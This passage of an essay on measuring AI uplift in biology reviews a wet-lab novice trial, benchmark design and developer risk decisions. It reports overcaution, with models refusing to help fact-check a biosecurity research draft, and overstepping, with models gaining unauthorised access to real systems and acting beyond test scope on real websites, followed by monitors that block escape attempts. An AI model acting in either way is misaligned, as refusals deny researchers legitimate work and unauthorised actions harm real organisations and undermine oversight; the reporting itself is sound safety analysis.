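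Before the trial began, the team chose completion of the three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production) as its main measure. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group. The success rates in the table are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. The risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so 1 means no difference.

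| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Cell culture came closest, with the AI group succeeding about six days sooner on average and typically needing three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a difference that is significant taken alone. But this result is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues tested several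 tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who stopped attending weakens the random assignment.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that treats each task as a sequence, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

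### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the main result is imprecise. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The result is more informative in percentage points. Hong and colleagues put the true difference between 9.9 points in favour of the internet group and 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. That is a gain of 15 points, well outside the trial's range. But the forecast also implies that AI makes success 2.25 times as likely, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio, because so few people succeeded that even doubling the success rate would add only a few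 points.

The team had planned the trial's size around success rates of 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the main results were in, so it deserves more caution than the registered comparisons. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that there was probably no large effect but there were signs of a modest one.

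The forecasters seem to have taken the result seriously. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk converged once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

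### Failures before the manual work

Some people took the trial as proof that manual skill is what stops novices, and the cloning results seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested supplies, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so 44 appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench despite having the right supplies.

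Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this in November 2026 by reviewing the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people whose requests counted as correct had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The table shows how many people passed each stage, judged by their last attempt.

| Stage | People in the AI group |
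|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested supplies | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested supplies and 31 chose DNA or a method that could not have worked. Only 17 failed with a workable plan. The success rate at the bench therefore looks like 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

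The models often gave wrong advice about which DNA to choose, even though this choice is made by comparing sequences on a computer, where one would expect AI to be most useful. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness. People with AI first requested supplies sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

The reanalysis can't show how many more people would have succeeded with a better plan. The 29 who got the plan right may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, and some of the other 31 might have failed even with a workable plan. If all 31 had had one and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12, but the total would still be 12 if none of the 31 had the manual skill. These counts cover one task in one group, so they don't show whether AI users chose badly more often than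 people using only the internet.

A wrong choice isn't always the model's fault. The user may have left out a necessary detail or ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models cope much better with poor prompts than the 2025 models did, and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find more benefit. That seems likely, but someone would have to run the trial to find out whether the better advice helps people more.

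### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when they work entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on questions and design tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Some novices could use several AI models and others only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

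Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The figure of 4.16 compares their odds of answering correctly (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not the number of answers they got right.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | | 22.2% |
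| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | | 42.2% | 60.5% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) | |

Novices using AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But on most of the benchmarks, the best model alone outscored novices who could use several models. On the molecular biology test, it scored nearly twice as high as they did.

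One explanation is that novices changed correct answers. More than four in five tried to verify what the models told them, but a novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a model is right half the time, and its user rejects 40% of its correct answers and fixes 10% of its wrong ones. The user then scores 35% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), while the model alone would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models scored higher. In the Active Site trial, though, deferring to a model that had picked the wrong DNA would have wasted days of work. Deferring is a good policy only when the model is usually right, which is hard for a novice to judge.

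Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where novices with AI beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model may help on open-ended questions. However, the novices also had the internet, and a few found the exam's questions online, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working with a model.

AI gave no measurable benefit on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the internet group didn't have to find it. This fits the objection that a model adds little when a person already has the right document. But the participants' instructions accidentally left something out, which makes this result less reliable.

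The most important part of the study had only ten participants, who had no science background and answered the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program in Python, did the design and coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts, so an ordinary novice might get less help from the same models.

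The UK AI Security Institute's study of protocol writing supports the same conclusion. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol. How much this raises the chance of success depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 34% of the AI group would have, and if 50% had succeeded, 82% of the AI group would have.

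A protocol counts as feasible here if it scores at least 5 out of 10 on a rubric, since any lower score means it lacks an essential component. The institute had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the rubric was meaningful. But the people in the study only had to produce a written protocol, and the Active Site trial suggests how much can go wrong between that and a finished experiment.

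### What sceptics doubt, and the replies

Sceptics argue that text can't teach manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. It describes a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that trained scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

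Yet the trial also gives some support to Jia and colleagues, who argue that basic laboratory skills take only weeks to learn, partly because many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Over 39 sessions totaling 156 hours, or about four working weeks, 78% of people without AI learned to pipette to the required accuracy and 55% kept cells alive through three rounds of growth. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be much harder, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Novices did worst on tasks that also required more planning.

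A stronger objection is that the trial supplied a working laboratory and a stock of supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It also split the work into separate exercises, so nobody had to carry one result through to the next, and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the people who succeeded could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. These conditions make the work look easier than it is, although participants also could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, which makes it look harder.

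User error can also limit the help people get. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Novices may also leave out details that an expert would mention, or fail to notice a wrong answer. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

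More practice with AI might reduce these errors, but the evidence is mixed. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The UK institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Causation could run in either direction, because someone whose experiment is going well has more to ask about.

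The best-supported reply to the sceptics is that models have improved. The 2026 models avoid some of the mistakes that spoiled the cloning task, and the best of them score much higher than o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. But they are still not fully reliable in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and the areas where models still fall short.

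Models could plausibly help people by interpreting images, but the evidence for this is weaker. Models first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025, about when the trial took place, so participants had little time to benefit from later progress. In the trial, participants who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

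Automation could remove the need for some manual skill, though an attacker would still need access to the machines. OpenAI describes laboratory work in which a model proposed new changes to experimental procedures without human guidance. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes the early examples as AI directing the design of experiments while people do the physical work, and treats automation of that work as a future possibility.

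The last reply is that novices may be the wrong people to study. GovAI points out that agents let expert users test and refine far more designs than before. An expert can ask precise questions, recognise bad advice and do the manual work, and may already have a laboratory. This is the only reply that addresses equipment as well as skill. But experts need less help, and there are far fewer of them. The Active Site trial doesn't show how much AI helps experts because it excluded anyone with much experience.

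### Why agents can succeed when their users fail

The cloning figures show how strong agents and disappointing novices can coexist. Of the people with AI, 78% requested supplies (60 of 77), 48% of those had a workable plan (29 of 60), and 41% of those completed the work (12 of 29). Multiplying the three gives the overall rate:

0.78 × 0.48 × 0.41 = 0.16

Agent tests in biology mostly measure the middle number. If a better model gave everyone who requested supplies a workable plan, and nothing else changed, the overall rate would double to 32%. If everyone also got as far as requesting supplies, the rate would reach 41%, and it could go higher only if the model also improved people's bench work. The calculation assumes that people with bad plans were as good at bench work as those with workable ones, so the true gain could be smaller.

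AI can raise people's scores a great deal. On the DNA design task from ABC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' participants averaged 0.78 out of 1 with AI and 0.17 without it. They could program, and their task ended with a file that a computer could mark. Participants in the Active Site trial, by contrast, had to recognise that they faced a design problem, explain it to a chatbot, judge the answer and then carry it out by hand.

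A study of novices in a biology laboratory gives little reassurance about hacking, because an agent attacking a computer carries out its own plan and doesn't rely on a person to understand and perform the steps. The same knowledge score can therefore understate what an agent can do in software and overstate how much a beginner gains in the laboratory.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test supports the claim that a model can answer an expert's well-posed question. Further evidence is needed to show that novices with the model will complete more experiments, and in 2025 the best available evidence suggested a modest effect. The trial measured novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, so it doesn't support the claim that AI can't help anyone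 make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues say it may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

### How quickly a human study dates

Developers released four new leading models during the trial, according to an essay one of its authors wrote for METR (2026). Participants got GPT-5 partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The team published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by the reanalysis in November the models were more than a year old.

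Preparing a trial takes even longer than running it. Four people worked for more than a year on this one, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. A benchmark is much cheaper to repeat on a new model, but the METR essay points out that this advantage matters less when models surpass the experts within months.

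The estimate of how much AI helps depends on the models and on how well people use them, and both are changing. The internet group's results should stay useful for longer because they show how far novices get in eight weeks without AI, which experts disagreed widely about before the trial. If a later team finds a 30% completion rate with AI, it can make a rough comparison with the internet group's rate, but it would still need its own control group to measure the difference properly.

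The METR essay proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean, while developers continue to run the benchmarks on every model. A model could still be in use for months before anyone studies the people using it. If a later trial finds that the model helps people more than expected, a developer that hosts it can tighten the safeguards, but can't do so for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

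## How evaluators are repairing and replacing the tests

Developers can't run a laboratory trial on every new model, so they will keep judging most models by cheaper tests. Evaluators are redesigning those tests for agents, working out which old questions are still informative, and using studies of people to check what the scores mean. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped giving models live internet access in its own evaluations, which added a practical obstacle.

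### Designing tests for agents

Liu and colleagues, who built ABC-Bench, set out seven principles for agent tests in biosecurity.

| Principle | What the test-maker does |
|---|---|
| Measure dual-use abilities | Chooses tasks that could help someone cause serious harm, guided by past attempts and new technology, without publishing dangerous details |
| Test AIs as agents | Supplies web search and other tools that real products have |
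| Cover diverse abilities | Samples many kinds of relevant work, across several benchmarks if necessary |
| Cover a chain of steps | Matches tasks to steps on a route to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results |
| Score objectively | Has a program check the finished work, in preference to a person or another model |
| Run quickly | Avoids slow manual marking, because new models appear so often |
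| Specify human baselines | Reports exactly which people the models are up against |

Some of these principles make others harder to follow. A program can easily check a script or a data file, so objective scoring and speed both favour tasks that end in code. Liu and colleagues consider this the most important limitation of ABC-Bench's coverage, because an agent that can find and understand the biology can do most of each task by programming. They want future versions to test more of the work that isn't coding.

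OpenAI accepted slower marking for wider coverage when it built LifeSciBench, which tests how well a model helps with research, not how hazardous it is. Each task resembles a request to a knowledgeable colleague, and the model answers in its own words. OpenAI lists 173 scientists as contributors and 453 experts as reviewers, and the marking scheme has 19,020 criteria. Some tasks, such as weighing evidence and communicating results, can't be marked by running a file, so a person or another AI model has to judge each answer against its criteria. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried using a model to mark written laboratory instructions and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

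Human baselines are cheap by comparison. Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each finished task, so the 34 expert results they published cost about $6,800 in fees. But $200 is only $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours, which may be too little to get a specialist's best work. The team suspects that experts would have scored higher if they had received feedback on their first task before starting the next, and recommends letting them use their normal software. It also points out that there is no agreed definition of an expert, and that other groups of experts would score differently.

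Evaluators usually add new tests without retiring the old ones. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* observes that LAB-Bench and other benchmarks from the "chatbot" era have persisted into the era of agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a newer test in which an agent has to decide whether a pattern in genetic data reflects biology or noise, and whether the data can answer the question. This is closer to a scientist's judgement than any multiple-choice question, but GeneBench-Pro isn't a hazard test, so someone would still have to establish how its scores relate to misuse.

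Agent tests are also harder to interpret than exams. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, draw on their own evaluations to show how much a result depends on the way evaluators define, design, run, score and document a test. Suppose two teams each report that an agent completed 40% of the same biology tasks. The first team counted refusals as failures and stopped every run at 2 million tokens, while the second excluded refusals and allowed 50 million. The first team's agent is probably much more capable.

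Recording these choices takes almost no effort, and plotting success against tokens would deal with one of them. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* is mainly for policymakers, who often get results without the choices behind them. Good documentation may help readers notice that a test measures the wrong ability, but it won't fix the test.

The preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about how far even good tests are from measuring risk. Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews hundreds of papers on benchmarks, studies of people, screening and safeguards to examine how scores connect to real-world risk and what work remains. Turner used a large team of AI agents to check the draft's facts, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the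 checking by hand. Refusals that keep a public model from helping an attacker can therefore also slow research on the tests.

### Finding the questions that still carry information

Evaluators can also get more information from the questions they already have. An ordinary exam score counts every question equally, even those that all recent models get right. Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, gives questions different weights because, as the AI research institute Ai2 explains, some are harder than others and some are better at distinguishing strong performers from weak ones.

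The usual formula adds one number to the S-shaped curve that illustrated saturation in cyber tests. A model of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

where *s* is the question's power to separate models. The higher *s* is, the more steeply the chance of success rises around the question's difficulty. The table applies the formula to four invented questions and two invented models.

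| Question | Difficulty | Power to separate | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| D | 7 | 1 | 0.2% | 2% |

Question B nearly separates the two models by itself. Question A is too easy for both, and D is too hard. Question C is suitably difficult, but the better model scores only slightly higher on it, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

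Statisticians use information, s² × P × (1 − P), to measure how much a question reveals about a model's ability. For a model of ability 2, the information is 1 for question B and about 0.018 for question A, so an evaluator would need about 57 questions like A to learn as much as from one like B.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates them from a table of which questions each model answered correctly. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and separating powers that make those answers most likely.

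RAND applied this method to hazard tests in August 2026. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a scheme for interpreting tasks to identify new AI capabilities. The researchers found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

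A total score can hide gains of that kind. Suppose 80 of a test's 100 questions are so easy that every recent model gets them right, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 20 from 25% to 75%. The total rises only from 85% to 95%, although the success rate on the hard questions has tripled. Saturated totals such as the WMDP biology scores may have hidden some of the progress that matters most. But the link between the hard tasks and real-world risk is still theoretical, and evaluators can't confirm it from the models' answers.

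The method takes little extra work because it reuses answers that evaluators have already collected, and it could reduce the amount of testing needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicts the models' performance from 1% to 3% of the questions, or roughly 50 to 150. A test that short is easier to leak, and a developer could more easily train a model on it, even by accident.

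Exam boards usually have answers from thousands of people, while AI evaluators have far fewer models, many of them closely related and trained on similar data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the conditions of human testing that the standard methods assume. Even with 192 models, evaluators have at most 192 answers from which to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

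A question's difficulty also depends on the tools available. A question about a fact that few models remember is hard in a closed-book exam but may be trivial with a search engine. An evaluator who keeps the old difficulty estimate and lets a new model search will mistake better access for more knowledge. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the difficulties again whenever the tools change. A single ability score also doesn't describe a model that knows the biology but can't write the program, a pattern that DISSECT's matched tasks revealed. Ai2's BenchMIRT uses a version of the theory that estimates several abilities at once, which suits such models better but requires even more data.

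### Re-anchoring a cheap test to a costly study

Item response theory can rank models by ability, but it can't show how capable a model must be to be dangerous. To estimate that, evaluators have to relate test scores to a measure closer to actual harm. They can do this by re-anchoring, which means running a cheap test alongside an expensive study, fitting the relation between the two results, and repeating the process when models gain new tools or types of input. METR has proposed a laboratory trial about every six months, which would provide the expensive study.

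The evaluator picks several models, from weak to strong, and fixes the conditions of use, including the tools and the token budget. Each model takes the cheap test, and a different group of novices uses each model in a harmless laboratory exercise. The evaluator plots the share of novices who finish the exercise against the model's score and fits a line. The evaluator then uses the line to find the score that corresponds to the most help the developer is willing to give without extra safeguards.

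In a hypothetical example, a developer adds safeguards once a model would enable 25% of novices to finish the exercise. The developer runs one study with text-only chatbots and another once models can interpret photographs of failed experiments.

| Knowledge score | Novices who finish, text only | Novices who finish, text and photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 30% | 43% |

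The text-only results lie on the line

share who finish = 0.5 × score − 10

which reaches 25% at a score of 70%. With photographs the line becomes

share who finish = 0.6 × score − 5

and reaches 25% at a score of 50%. The old limit of 70% has to fall by 20 points, although the exam and the developer's tolerance for risk are the same as before. A new model that scores 62% would have passed under the old limit, when it would have helped about 21% of novices to finish. Now it would help about 32%.

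The second study should include at least one model from the first. If that model helps people more once they can send it photographs, the photographs are responsible for the improvement. Without that comparison, the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of photographs from other differences between old and new models.

A real limit would be much less precise than 50%. If each of the three groups had 75 people, about the size of the groups in the Active Site trial, chance alone could put the new limit anywhere from about 38% to 62%, and a cautious developer would choose the lower figure. At Active Site's cost per participant, the three groups would cost about $2.8 million.

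An evaluator could save money by using an agent test as an intermediate step. Agents cost little to rerun, so the evaluator could update the relation between exam scores and agent scores every few months and run the study of people only once or twice a year. But errors from both steps would accumulate. Zhang and colleagues have already collected some useful data by testing novices and models on the same benchmarks. But each participant with AI could use several models, so the results don't show how much more help people get as one model's score rises.

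Re-anchoring can't remove the last gap, because the costly study is itself a proxy in which novices grow harmless cells in a supplied laboratory rather than make a weapon. The fitted line is also unreliable outside the range of models in the study. In the example, a model that scores 95% is stronger than any that novices have used, so the developer would be guessing that the line stays straight. A line fitted to chatbots that advise people also gives no information about an agent that does the work itself.

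### How developers weigh the evidence

Anthropic based its decisions in late 2026 on several kinds of evidence, and the most demanding decision relied heavily on work with experts. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had revised the threshold for new weapons a month earlier, so verdicts from before and after August may not be comparable.

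Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Its full set of evaluations showed only modest differences between the new model and Mythos 5.1, and several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved. Anthropic therefore applied the expanded biological safeguards it already used for its Fable models. This is a comparative argument like Meta's for Code World Model, but it rests partly on evidence that an exam score alone couldn't provide, namely specific failures that would stop a model from replacing an expert.

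In November, Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

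The exercise tests something much closer to CB-2 than a question set can, because it shows what specialists produce with the model. But the time savings are based on graders' estimates and participants' opinions, not measured against teams that worked without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic could easily answer the first objection by publishing the required feasibility score before the next exercise, though it would still have to revise the score when conditions changed, as in the re-anchoring example.

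The verdict also affects who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model available to everyone with strong biology and cyber safeguards, and to approved organisations with fewer. If evaluators corrected for refusals, both versions would score nearly the same on a knowledge test, but the hazard would differ because the users and safeguards do.

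In its cyber decision on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave most weight to the model's attacks on hardened software. In biology, the company also uses outside testers such as SecureBio, which combines question sets, agent tests and conversations with specialists. SecureBio's conclusions can be judgments rather than scores. In one pre-release assessment, it considered both the models' strong reasoning and their blind spots on dual-use topics, and concluded that their ability to help expert actors plan remained a critical concern.

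Google DeepMind relied more on question tests than Anthropic or OpenAI did when Epoch AI compared them in mid-2025, but that comparison is now weak evidence of how Google DeepMind weighs tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ partly because they were testing different subjects. OpenAI could let an agent attack real software and see whether it succeeded, whereas Anthropic had to judge from written reports whether a biological plan would work.

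### Testing without the live internet

A test that reflects how people use agents should normally include a browser. Several incidents in the second half of 2026 made evaluators less willing to provide one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

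In a fourth case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag task, with the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but it no longer is.

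On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the earlier incidents. Even so, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

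The suspension protects other people's websites, but tests may no longer match how models are used. A developer that relied on a test without search to rule out a hazard would again be measuring what the model remembers.

Evaluators have several partial substitutes for the live web. A fixed collection of saved pages is safe and useful for fair comparisons, but it goes out of date. Read-only access to a list of approved sites keeps the pages current and stops an agent from submitting anything, but some research depends on forms and interactive databases. A person could approve each risky action, but this would make runs slow and expensive.

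Developers are also building automatic monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools should alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's equivalent blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment and ends the task. A monitor that stops harmless runs will lower scores, so evaluators need to report how often it intervened.

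Clearer instructions might help too. Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of the October failures by stating each test's target, permitted actions and network limits. But users give agents vague tasks every day, and a test with unusually careful instructions won't show how an agent behaves without them.

An evaluator could estimate how much live web access would raise a model's score by comparing older models' results on the same tasks with the live web and in a sealed test, where they had only saved pages. If an older model scored 60% with saved pages and 70% on the live web, the evaluator could add ten points to a new model's sealed score. That correction would be rough, because a model that searches better may gain more from the live web. A model that does well in a sealed test has still shown that it can do those tasks, unless the saved pages gave it unusual help.
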